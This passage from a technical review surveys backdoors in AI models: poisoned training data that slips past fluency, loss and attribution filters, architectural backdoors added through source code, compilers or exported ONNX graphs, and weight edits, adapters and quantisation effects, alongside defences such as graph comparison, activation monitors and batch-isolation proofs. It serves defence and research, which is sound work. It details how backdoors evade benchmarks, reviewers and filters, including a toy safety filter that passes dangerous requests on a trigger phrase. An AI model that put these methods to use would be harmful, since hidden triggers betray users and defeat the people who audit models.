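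Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested both filters on poisoned data that developers would have reason to want because it could raise benchmark scores. They fine-tuned two models, with 3 billion and 4 billion weights, on three tasks in five scenarios, with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. In all 30 set-ups, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs.

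Some of the gains were artificial. In four of the five scenarios the attacker also controlled the benchmark, and in three of these the developer trained on the benchmark's test questions or rewritten versions of them. The remaining scenario is more informative because the benchmark was untouched. Scores rose by 2.3 to 37.3 points, and the attack success rate was 92% to 100%. This shows that poison can accompany a real improvement, but doesn't establish that it causes one. For two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned model with one that had received no extra training, so clean data might have raised the scores just as much.

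The attack was much weaker when the poison took the form of preferences between two answers. Scores still rose, but the backdoor worked on at most 30% of triggered inputs.

Neither filter recognised the poison as suspicious:

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Fluency filter, AUROC | Loss filter, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
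| Sentiment of tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Open-ended questions | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the filter tended to rate poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones, because the poison looked more normal than the clean text. An AUROC of 0.084 means a random poisoned example got a higher suspicion score than a random clean one in only 8.4% of pairs. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the fluency filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned general-knowledge questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two tasks. The trigger in those two tasks was an ordinary topic, so the poisoned inputs contained no strange text.

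The loss filter probably failed because the researchers applied it after the model had trained on the data twice and learnt the backdoor. An unfamiliar answer has a high loss at first, but the loss falls as the model learns it. The poisoned answers within a task also all taught the same behaviour, which made them easy to predict.

Wu and colleagues point out that filtering in the opposite direction might help. Flagging the most fluent text would change the three AUROCs to 0.586, 0.902 and 0.916, and flagging the lowest losses would give AUROCs of at least 0.971. But a defender does not know in advance which direction to choose, because a backdoor triggered by a strange string would make the text less fluent. Flagging both ends of the range would catch both kinds but raise more false alarms, many of them on simple or repetitive clean examples. Wu and colleagues also ran each set-up only once.

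### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

A defender who has seen a model misbehave can look for the training examples that caused it. The basic method is to compare gradients. Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of a training example *z*, and *g*(*b*) the gradient that would make the bad output *b* more likely. A small training step on *z* makes *b* more likely roughly in proportion to *g*(*b*) · *g*(*z*). If *g*(*b*) is (2, 1), an example with gradient (3, 1) has a product of 7 and pushed the model towards the bad output, while one with gradient (−1, 1) has a product of −1 and pushed it slightly away. The defender can rank all the training data by this product and treat the highest-ranked examples as suspects.

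In a model with billions of weights, the signal from a single example is faint. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared six existing methods of this kind on three backdoored models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Only 4% to 8% of the top 250 suspects were poisoned, about the same as in a random selection. Their own method compares examples by the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and by how those activations would have to change for the model to start the answer. At least 99.7% of its top 250 suspects were poisoned. It can also identify the words in an example that mattered most, which might reveal the trigger.

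Li and colleagues obtained this near-perfect result by starting from outputs in which the backdoor had already activated, so the method helps to investigate an incident but cannot find a backdoor that nobody has noticed. The test prompts probably also closely resembled the poisoned ones, which would make matches easier to find than when poison takes many forms.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested a case in which the training data and the bad behaviour look nothing alike. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers collected such answers from two fine-tuned models, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a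 random secure one, was 0.865 for the Mistral model but only 0.604 for the Qwen model.

The method is fast enough for routine use. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of these examples that best matched a collection of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their refusals, with little or no loss of ability. A developer can do this before anything has gone wrong, but must supply examples of the behaviour to look for. A search for unsafe answers might miss poison that makes a model recommend needless scans.

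Deleting the suspect examples and retraining shows whether a ranking was right. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, removing the 30 most influential examples made a model safer than removing 30 picked by a safety classifier. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of influence matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting data only weakly. According to *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), the many harmless words in long answers also obscure the few that matter. Different methods can also attribute the same behavior to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, so a ranking from a single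 method is weak evidence that a particular supplier poisoned the data.

### Poison that no single document reveals

All of these filters judge examples one at a time, even if they compare each one with the rest of the data. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that a dataset can carry poison without any example looking harmful. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on stories and computer code written by another model with a social bias. None of the examples mentioned the group concerned, and the examples passed keyword filters and AI judges.

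The researchers measured bias with multiple-choice questions that don't give enough information to answer them. The correct choice is "unknown", and choosing the stereotyped answer raises the bias score. Training on the stories raised the three models' scores by an average of 25.2, 19.5 and 16.4 points across four biases, and the largest single rise was 46.3 points. These figures are the peaks reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Training on code had a smaller effect, 7.9 points on average, and training on mathematics had almost no effect, perhaps because a worked solution leaves little room for variation. The bias also appeared in Llama's answers to open questions, where the share that an AI judge considered biased rose by 26 to 62 percentage points.

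Cho and colleagues state that scores on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks typically changed by no more than about 0.1 percentage points, but the unit is in some doubt. They list changes of 0.03 to 0.05 points for the coding test, but that test has fewer than 1,000 problems, so one problem changes a model's score by at least 0.1 points. The figures may be averages over several models. If they are fractions instead of percentage points, some scores fell by as much as 12 points, which would have been enough to raise suspicion.

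A bias too small to detect in single documents can still be detected across a whole set. Suppose that poisoning shifts some measurable property of every document by 0.05 standard deviations. A filter that scores single documents by this property has an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than guessing. But the average over 3,700 documents, the maximum size of the story sets, has a standard error of 1/√3,700, or 0.016 standard deviations. The shift is three times that, so comparing averages would reveal it.

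Cho and colleagues propose a test that uses this effect. For each example, a model calculates how much more probable the text becomes when a sentence stating the suspected bias comes before it. The test averages this change over the dataset and does the same for 20 neutral sentences of the same grammatical form. It flags the dataset if the average for the bias sentence is more than three standard deviations above the mean for the neutral sentences. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. With so few neutral datasets, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 22%.

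The test detected all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias, which had generally shifted the models less. It also requires the defender to know which bias to look for and to have the model that generated the data. When a different model did the scoring, the test falsely flagged neutral datasets.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of filters on a similar kind of poison. Their datasets consisted of short answers to ordinary instructions, and models trained on them came to favour a particular politician, country or religion. Even with a full description of the attack, including its target, an AI judge flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples.

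The 2018 methods did no better. GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's target as its favourite in 30% to 64% of answers after activation clustering and in 36% to 78% after spectral signatures, the same range as after deleting a random tenth of the data. However, every example in these datasets was poisoned, so the methods had no clean majority to compare the poison against. The researchers also took their measurements from a general-purpose text model instead of one trained on the suspect data, which removed the effect that both methods rely on. The test is therefore unfair to the methods as originally described, but it is realistic for a developer who gets a whole dataset from one bad source.

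### Data checks that remain useful

Simple text filters are still worth running because many attacks are not this subtle. Draganov and colleagues also tried their filters on a conventional backdoor triggered by a strange string. A word-frequency filter and an AI judge given no information about the attack each caught every poisoned example, with false-positive rates of 0% and 6% respectively.

Checking content against an outside standard can catch poison that looks normal. Improta ran a program that scans code for known security flaws. With 60 poisoned examples in the data, it found 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. With 240, it found 149 and wrongly flagged 38. It missed about 40% of the poison, but its best F1 score, 0.70, was far above those of the two activation methods. It also does not need a trained model. Screening medical claims against a knowledge graph, a database of established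 medical facts, works the same way.

Having another model rewrite every training example gives mixed results. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, rewriting cut the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers that favoured one politician from 78% to 24%, but the share that favoured a country rose from 36% to 52%. Wu and colleagues found that rewriting removed almost all triggers made of rare or invisible characters, but backdoors triggered by a topic survived.

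Limiting how much data comes from any one source may help against diffuse poison. With *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 among 6,000, which suggests that the effect depends on the poisoned share and that adding clean data weakens it. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, so a developer cannot rely on dilution against both.

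Even a good filter flags too many pretraining documents for anyone to check. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate flags about a million clean ones. A developer can delete every flagged document unread and lose only about 1% of the data, but then will not know whether there was an attack or how much poison remains. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

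## Backdoors in a model's architecture and how they are found

An architectural backdoor is in the model's computation graph, so searching the training data for poison won't find it. The backdoor remains even if a developer trains the model on clean data.

### An added path that training cannot remove

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of operations that produce a score for each label. An attacker can add a second path that checks the same picture for a trigger and joins the main path further on. When the trigger is absent, the second path adds zero to the values on the main path, leaving them unchanged. When the trigger is present, the second path outputs values that outweigh the main ones or replace the model's answer with one the attacker chose.

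If the added path outputs exactly zero whenever the trigger is absent, the altered model answers every question without the trigger exactly as the original does. Its benchmark scores are therefore identical, and a longer benchmark, or one that reports each topic separately, would not reveal the backdoor.

Retraining changes only the weights, so it doesn't alter the added path, which consists of fixed operations with no weights. The rest of the model also doesn't learn to compensate for the path, because a path that outputs zero causes no errors for training to correct.

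The backdoor lasts only as long as the developer keeps the altered architecture. Loading the trained weights into a trusted copy of the architecture would remove the added path.

### From one pattern to any trigger

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). They added a path to the architecture that made image classifiers fail when a picture contained a small checkerboard. They compared this backdoor with two attacks on the weights, poisoning the training data and editing the finished weights by hand. For the first test, they trained 50 models per attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels, and kept the best, as an attacker could.

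| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded gradually | No effect left |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | No effect left |
| Added path | 80.2% | 10.0% | Still worked | Still worked |

The last two columns come from other datasets. In the fine-tuning test, a classifier of German traffic signs learnt to recognise Belgian ones. In the retraining test, the researchers discarded all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. With the trigger present, the network with the added path did no better than guessing.

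The backdoor path in this first design was still slightly active on ordinary pictures, which slightly reduced accuracy and meant that the model might learn to cancel it out during training. The backdoor could also make the model give a wrong answer, but the attacker could not choose which one.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed these limits. Their added paths can respond to any trigger and can force a particular answer. The researchers sorted the possible designs into 12 types by how the path detects the trigger, how its signal travels through the network and whether the attacker chooses the wrong answer. They trained a network of each type on CIFAR-10. All 12 backdoors worked on every triggered picture without lowering the network's accuracy.

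Altered and unaltered networks trained from the same random starting point ended up with weights that were identical down to the last bit, so a defender who examines only the weights of such a model cannot detect the change. The added operations slowed the network by only 3.5% to 8% for 11 of the 12 types. The other type made it more than 100 times slower, which any user would notice. Most types needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code.

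Childress, Collyer and Knapp's 2025 survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, attributes another test to Langford and colleagues, in which the backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs after retraining on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The 2024 version of Langford and colleagues' paper contains no such test. Its evidence on retraining is the networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and a mathematical argument that, in one design, the output on a triggered input does not depend on the weights. That argument covers any amount of retraining on any dataset, provided the path recognises the trigger reliably.

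### Compilers, exported files and shared components

A developer who reads every line of a model's source code can still miss an added path, because a compiler translates that code into instructions for a particular kind of chip before the model runs. In ImpNet, an attack from 2024, Clifford and colleagues put the harmful code in the compiler, which added the path during translation. According to Childress and colleagues, the source code stays clean, and accuracy on ordinary inputs does not change. Only someone who inspects the compiled model can see the added path.

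An attacker can also edit the file to which a developer exports a finished model. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) did this to two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, stored in ONNX, a widely used format that holds both the computation graph and the weights. They added a path to the graph that shifted the model's activations when a prompt began with a trigger phrase. This stopped the model's safeguards from working, and more than 60% of harmful requests then succeeded.

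In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the attack to models that handle both pictures and text. Their added path also shifts the model's activations, by a fixed amount that the attacker calculates in advance from a few dozen examples. The effects depended on what the attacker wanted:

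- Two models that answer questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA, refused between 98.7% and 100% of harmless questions.
- The same two models judged every harmful picture in two collections to be harmless.
- Three image generators produced violent pictures from harmless descriptions. A checking model found violence in less than 1% of pictures without the trigger and in 27% to 100% with it, depending on the generator and the descriptions.
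- In an image search, the share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%. The search also became much worse at finding the right picture, with its success rate falling from 34.8% to 11.7%.

The question-answering models' accuracy on questions without the trigger did not change. Many products reuse the same text-processing component, so one altered component could put a backdoor in several of them. Some models also require users to run the publisher's code on their computers to load them, and Briglia and colleagues point out that many legitimate models require this too. If a trusted software library already includes the architecture, using the library's version avoids the risk of running the publisher's code.

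### What reviewers notice

Langford and colleagues tested whether people could spot the added code. They recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral students in fields related to machine learning. The participants first looked at pairs of models, spending a minute on the code of each, and said which they would rather use. In the 36 comparisons that included an altered model, they chose it 12 times, or 33%. They mostly gave familiarity and coding style as their reasons.

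The researchers then explained architectural backdoors and gave participants two minutes to look for suspicious parts in each file. Participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of altered models, the 37% that the paper reports. The paper's text also gives a figure of 10 out of 55, but those 55 reviews include 25 of models without a backdoor. In ten of those 25, participants suspected harmless code.

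Detection rates varied widely between backdoors. Participants found two of the six backdoors in eight of 11 reviews, and the other four in only three of 19. They also had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. Langford and colleagues describe the results as anecdotal because the study was small.

They gave the same six altered files to two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, and asked three differently worded questions about each file. Bard clearly identified the backdoor in eight of 18 attempts (44%), and GPT-3.5 did so in one of 18. Only Bard did better than people, although the paper's summary states that language models did. Both chatbots also listed harmless parts as suspicious, including in two clean files. The chatbots date from January 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find.

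Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study with 14 people, three of them from industry. Each participant had 15 minutes to compare a clean and an altered version of the code for each of two models and say which they preferred. Eight preferred the altered version of one model, ten preferred the altered version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning that there might be a backdoor, they had five more minutes to search. One person found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other.

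These participants had the clean version of each file. A program that compares text files would have listed every changed line in less than a second, although someone would still have had to judge what the changes did.

### Comparing the exported graph with the intended one

A defender can make the same kind of comparison between graphs, which also catches changes made after the source code was written. The steps are:

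1. Build the intended graph from trusted source code with trusted tools.
2. List the operations in the intended graph and in the exported file, with the inputs of each.
3. Account for legitimate changes, such as two operations that the export tool merged to save time.
4. Trace where each unexplained operation gets its input and where its output goes.

Suppose a small classifier should have five operations. A convolution looks for local patterns in the picture, a ReLU sets negative values to zero, pooling shrinks the result, a linear operation turns it into a score for each label, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The comparison gives this list:

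| Operation | Input in the intended graph | Input in the exported graph |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Picture | Missing |
| ReLU | Convolution | Missing |
| Merged convolution and ReLU | Missing | Picture |
| Pooling | ReLU | Merged convolution and ReLU |
| Linear | Pooling | Pooling |
| Operation X | Missing | Picture |
| Addition | Missing | Linear and operation X |
| Softmax | Linear | Addition |

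Seven of the eight rows differ, but the first four have an innocent explanation: export tools often merge a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, and the merged operation computes the same thing. The remaining differences are operation X, the addition and the new input to the softmax. Together they form a path from the picture to the final probabilities that bypasses the convolution and the linear operation, the only two operations with learned weights.

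Running the model on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the backdoor, because operation X adds zero to their scores. Suppose the linear operation scores a picture 2.0 for "stop" and 0.5 for "speed limit". Without a trigger, the scores stay the same and the model answers "stop". If a trigger makes X add 10 to the "speed limit" score, that score rises to 10.5 and the answer changes to "speed limit".

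A path like this deserves investigation but does not prove an attack. Many standard networks contain shortcuts that carry values past some of their layers. Langford and colleagues show that the graph of YOLOv5, a popular and harmless object detection model, looks much like the graph of a backdoored model.

A defender who has no copy of the intended graph for comparison can still look for suspicious connections. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any architecture with a direct link from input to output. Langford and colleagues later built a backdoor that reads only the model's output, so this rule is not enough. They recommend checking every place where fixed operations handle data whose meaning an attacker could know in advance, such as the raw input or the final scores. Most networks have only a few such places.

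The comparison is reliable only if the intended graph is clean. If the attacker altered the published source code, both graphs contain the added path and the comparison shows no difference. The defender also has to inspect the version that will run, since a compiler like the one in ImpNet adds the path after the developer has exported the file. A publisher's digital signature on the file doesn't solve either problem.

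### Probing with varied inputs

Another approach is to run the model on many different inputs and look for sudden changes in its answers. This needs no reference model, and a successful probe directly shows that the hidden behaviour exists.

Finding the trigger by trying inputs can be hard. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is an exact sequence of four tokens at the start of the prompt. There are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, such sequences, so a tester who tried a million per second would need about 200,000 years to try them all. A trigger that is one ordinary word, like some of those Briglia and colleagues used, would turn up quickly in varied questions.

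Methods such as Neural Cleanse try to work out the trigger by following small changes in the model's output towards a larger one. If an added path in the architecture stays at zero until the whole trigger is present, there may be no small changes to follow.

A defender can also wait for the attacker to use the trigger. Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that measures how much a model's activations change from one layer to the next and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from that of clean inputs. For Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. It also identified the trigger word as the main cause in 499 of them, which would help an investigator confirm the backdoor. For the image-search model, BLIP, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs, with a false-positive rate of 9.9%.

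Briglia and colleagues tested the monitor only on their own attack, which shifts activations at a single layer, and they warn that the monitor might miss less abrupt changes.

### Formal verification

Testing can show that a model has a backdoor, but even a thousand clean answers don't prove that it has none. Formal verification is meant to provide that proof by analyzing every input in a given range at once.

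One method calculates the lowest and highest values that each operation can output. Suppose an operation computes max(0, *x* − 0.9), where *x* is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1. If the verifier considers only pictures in which *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, it can prove that the output is always zero. If *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the output can reach 0.1, so the proof fails.

Tools such as Reluplex and Marabou typically check all pictures that differ from a given example by no more than a small, fixed amount. They either prove that none of these pictures changes the model's answer or find one that does. The proof does not cover a trigger that changes the picture by more than that amount. This approach is hard to apply to text, where replacing a single word can change the whole meaning.

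The computation required also grows very quickly with model size. Childress and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten million weights, while the smallest language models in the 250-document study had 600 million. A proof about one version of the graph does not cover changes a compiler makes later.

### Proving that users in a batch cannot affect each other

Verification is much easier when the question is narrower. Hosted services often process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) presents the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that analyzes a model's computation graph and proves that no user's input can affect another user's output.

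An architectural backdoor can break the separation between users whose requests are processed in the same batch. Küchler and colleagues altered language models so that an attacker could read another user's answer or replace it. A third version shifted the model's activations to make it repeat the victim's prompt. With the best settings, three models repeated the prompt in 88% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack.

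The checker gives each user in the batch a number and follows those numbers through the graph in three stages:

1. It labels every value in the input with the number of the user it came from. Weights get a neutral label, since they belong to no user.
2. For each operation, it works out which users' data could influence each output value. If an operation adds two values, for example, the result gets the labels of both.
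3. It checks that every value in a user's final output carries only that user's label.

The second stage covers every route that data could take, whether or not a particular input activates it. An added path that copies data between users only after a trigger therefore affects the labels even when it is inactive. The check doesn't require knowing the trigger or running the model on a triggered prompt.

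Storing a full list of users for every value would take too much memory in a large batch, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest user numbers. When an operation combines values, it takes the minimum of the lowest numbers and the maximum of the highest. The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any label it is combined with unchanged. For a batch of three users, this gives:

| Value | Users who could influence it | Stored label |
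|---|---|---|
| A weight | None | (+∞, −∞) |
| Part of user 2's prompt | 2 | (2, 2) |
| The same value multiplied by a weight | 2 | (2, 2) |
| The sum of values from users 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | (1, 3) |
| That sum plus a value from user 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 3) |

Two equal numbers mean that the value depends on one user, while two different finite numbers mean that it mixes data from several users. The label (1, 3) does not show whether user 2 is involved, but the checker only needs to detect the mixture. Later operations can lower the first number or raise the second but never make them equal, so the checker cannot later mistake a mixture for a single user's data.

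The checker also marks random values. If an operation picks an item from a list at random, rather than always picking the third, the data could come from any user, so the checker has to allow for all of them.

This caution can cause false alarms. If a model mixed two users' data and a later step always cancelled the effect, the checker would still flag it. A pass is a proof, but it depends on several assumptions:

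- The server forms batches correctly and returns each answer to the right user.
- The compiler translates the graph faithfully, so a backdoor like ImpNet's could still appear afterwards.
- Any data that the service stores between steps, outside the graph, stays separate for each user.
- The sizes of inputs and outputs contain no secrets, and attackers learn nothing from timing, which the checker does not examine.

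Each proof also applies only to the input sizes that the checker examined. Küchler and colleagues advise operators to check every version they deploy, because a backdoor could be active only at certain sizes. The checker cannot handle models whose internal sizes depend on the data, and it needs a rule for every operation in the graph.

The check's most important limitation is that it proves only separation between users. A model that gives a dangerous answer when a user's own prompt contains a trigger would pass, because no data moves between users.

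Küchler and colleagues applied the checker to 1,680 ONNX files from 519 collections on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It proved that 361 files kept users separate, found leakage in 269, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. Before running the checker on a file, the researchers had to confirm that the file was valid, fix all its sizes, establish that it used batching, and have a rule for each of its operations. The check took less than 30 minutes on a rented server, even for the most complex models.

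The leaks in the 269 files appear accidental. They come from a standard operation that saves time by rounding values to 256 levels. The smallest and largest values in the whole batch set those levels. Suppose one user's values run from 0 to 1. Processed alone, a value of 0.2 falls exactly on level 51 and stays 0.2. If another user's values in the same batch go up to 10, the levels are ten times further apart, and the same 0.2 becomes 0.196. The first user's result then depends slightly on the second user's data. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit, but it breaks the separation that users expect.

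### Suspicious graphs on public sites

Security companies also scan public models for graphs that resemble known backdoors. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, Protect AI's scanner, examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face in about six months and raised 352,000 alerts about 51,700 models. The alerts cover all kinds of unsafe or suspicious content, including harmful code that runs when a user opens the file, so they do not measure how common architectural backdoors are. Elsewhere in their survey, they mention 57 suspicious ONNX graphs.

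They also note that, as of July 2025, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the flagged paths. They therefore call the paths suspicious rather than confirmed, although elsewhere they describe Protect AI's findings as the first confirmed examples of backdoors added during export. Without a demonstration that a trigger changes a model's output, the more cautious description is better. A scanner that looks for unusual connections will also flag unusual but harmless designs, and its error rate is hard to estimate because most public test collections contain few architectural backdoors.

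## Signs of tampering in weights and activations

A model whose computation graph matches the intended one can still have a backdoor in its weights. Anyone who can modify the finished model's file can add a backdoor without seeing the training data or repeating the original training. They can edit a few weights directly, fine-tune the model further or attach an adapter.

### How a finished model can be changed

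In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. The site disabled the repository after the two researchers publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

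Huynh and Hardouin report that the original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements about groups of people. It has no questions about the moon landing, so its score could not have revealed the edit. The result suggests the edit did little damage to one unrelated ability, but it does not establish their broader claim that the model's other facts stayed the same. They give no other benchmark. Their company was also preparing to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, so it had an interest in showing that benchmarks cannot catch tampering.

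A direct edit can also change what a model does. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited models that act as agents by issuing commands for a computer to run. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (units with their own small sets of weights) in the last feed-forward layer. They chose neurons that had almost no influence on ordinary answers. The edited model produced the planted command at least 98.8% of the time on recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and never in the trigger-free sessions they checked.

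Those figures come from scoring the model's predictions on recorded text. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the model also produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions when it wrote freely. In one set-up, it did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. On two larger models, the attack's success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%. The command in these tests only printed a harmless marker, and Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique.

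Benchmarks gave little sign of the edit. On a set of agent tasks, the pass rate of Qwen3.6-27B, one of the larger models, fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. These percentages match 41 and 37 tasks solved out of 88, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to an AI agent, Claude Code, which found it in February 2026. An attacker may therefore need less expertise than the paper's mathematics suggests.

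Further fine-tuning takes more computing power than a direct edit but can teach subtler trigger conditions. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* trained models to repair security flaws correctly in any project. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the models were also meant to insert one extra line, in this case a harmless log message. They had to recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, so a defender would have no secret word to search for.

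Coding agents make such changes more dangerous because they act on what the model writes. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account published in November, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. Zeng and colleagues point out that one short command can download a program of any length, so the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

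An adapter achieves a similar result with a small extra file. LoRA, a common type, leaves each large table of weights, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. Thin tables eight numbers wide add about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the model was a security filter with 1.5 billion weights that detected hidden instructions in text. An adapter trained on data containing a small fraction of poisoned examples gave it a reliable backdoor without reducing its accuracy on clean inputs.

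### Compression, hardware and the model that runs

Operators often store a model's weights at lower precision before deployment so that the model needs less memory. This step, called quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values.

The rounding errors are small but can change a decision. Suppose a model refuses a request when the sum of three values is above zero, and the values are 0.34, 0.34 and −0.66. The sum is 0.02, so the model refuses. Rounded to one decimal place, the values become 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7, which sum to −0.1, so the model complies.

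In an untampered model, the changes caused by rounding the weights are mostly scattered and harmless. But if an altered model's hidden behaviour falls just short of activating at full precision, rounding can activate it. The full-precision version would then pass a test that the compressed version would fail. Rounding can also remove a backdoor that was present in the original.

Differences between chips can have the same effect even when the weights are identical. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result, and different chips may add numbers in different orders. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK trained a model to exploit such differences. Its backdoor stayed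 dormant on an NVIDIA chip but ran a command on an Apple computer with the same weights. This was the vendor's own demonstration and involved no compression, but it shows that a backdoor can depend on rounding errors.

A defender therefore has to test the exact file that will be deployed, at its final precision and on the kind of hardware that will run it. Good results for the publisher's full-precision release do not carry over to a compressed copy.

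The weights a model runs with may differ from those in the file that was tested. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, describes a malicious program module that rewrites a model's weights in the graphics chip's memory after the model has loaded. The file on disk does not change, so checking it again would not reveal the tampering.

### Comparing weights with a reference model

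A defender who has the trusted original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. If every difference is zero, the weights are unchanged. Otherwise, defenders commonly measure the size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

The size does not reveal the purpose. Suppose a tiny filter gives each request a score by multiplying three inputs by three weights and adding the results, and blocks the request if the score is above zero. The inputs measure how dangerous the request looks, how routine it looks, and whether it contains a certain phrase (1 if so, 0 if not). Three people each change the filter:

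| Version | Weights | Size of change | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −2, 0) | – | The phrase has no effect |
| Retrained on more data | (3, −3, 0) | 1.41 | Every decision stays the same |
| Updated to stop a known scam | (2, −2, 1) | 1 | More requests with the phrase are blocked |
| Backdoored | (2, −2, −1) | 1 | Dangerous requests with the phrase get through |

The original filter gives a score of 0.8 to a request that scores 0.7 for danger and 0.3 for routine, and blocks it. When the phrase is added, the backdoored filter gives the request −0.2 and lets it through. The largest change in the table is harmless, and the scam update and the backdoor change the same weight by the same amount. To tell the scam update from the backdoor, the defender has to work out what the weight does or try requests that contain the phrase.

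In a large model, the pattern of weight changes can be more informative than their overall size. Zeng and colleagues advise comparing every model with its declared base, because fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, while their attack changes a few neurons a lot. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of 12,000 neurons by one unit, and an attacker changes seven of them by 100 units instead. The average change would rise only from 1 to about 1.06, which would attract no attention. But if the neurons were sorted by how much they changed, all seven would be at the top.

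Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that leading AI agents can spot abnormal edits of this kind. Zeng and colleagues had an agent build a detector that works without the original model. In their test, the detector flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. At those rates, on a site with 10,000 models, ten of them edited, it would catch about nine edited models and flag about 970 clean ones. That may be acceptable for deciding which models to examine further, but not for removing models automatically.

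One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, was more cautious, saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

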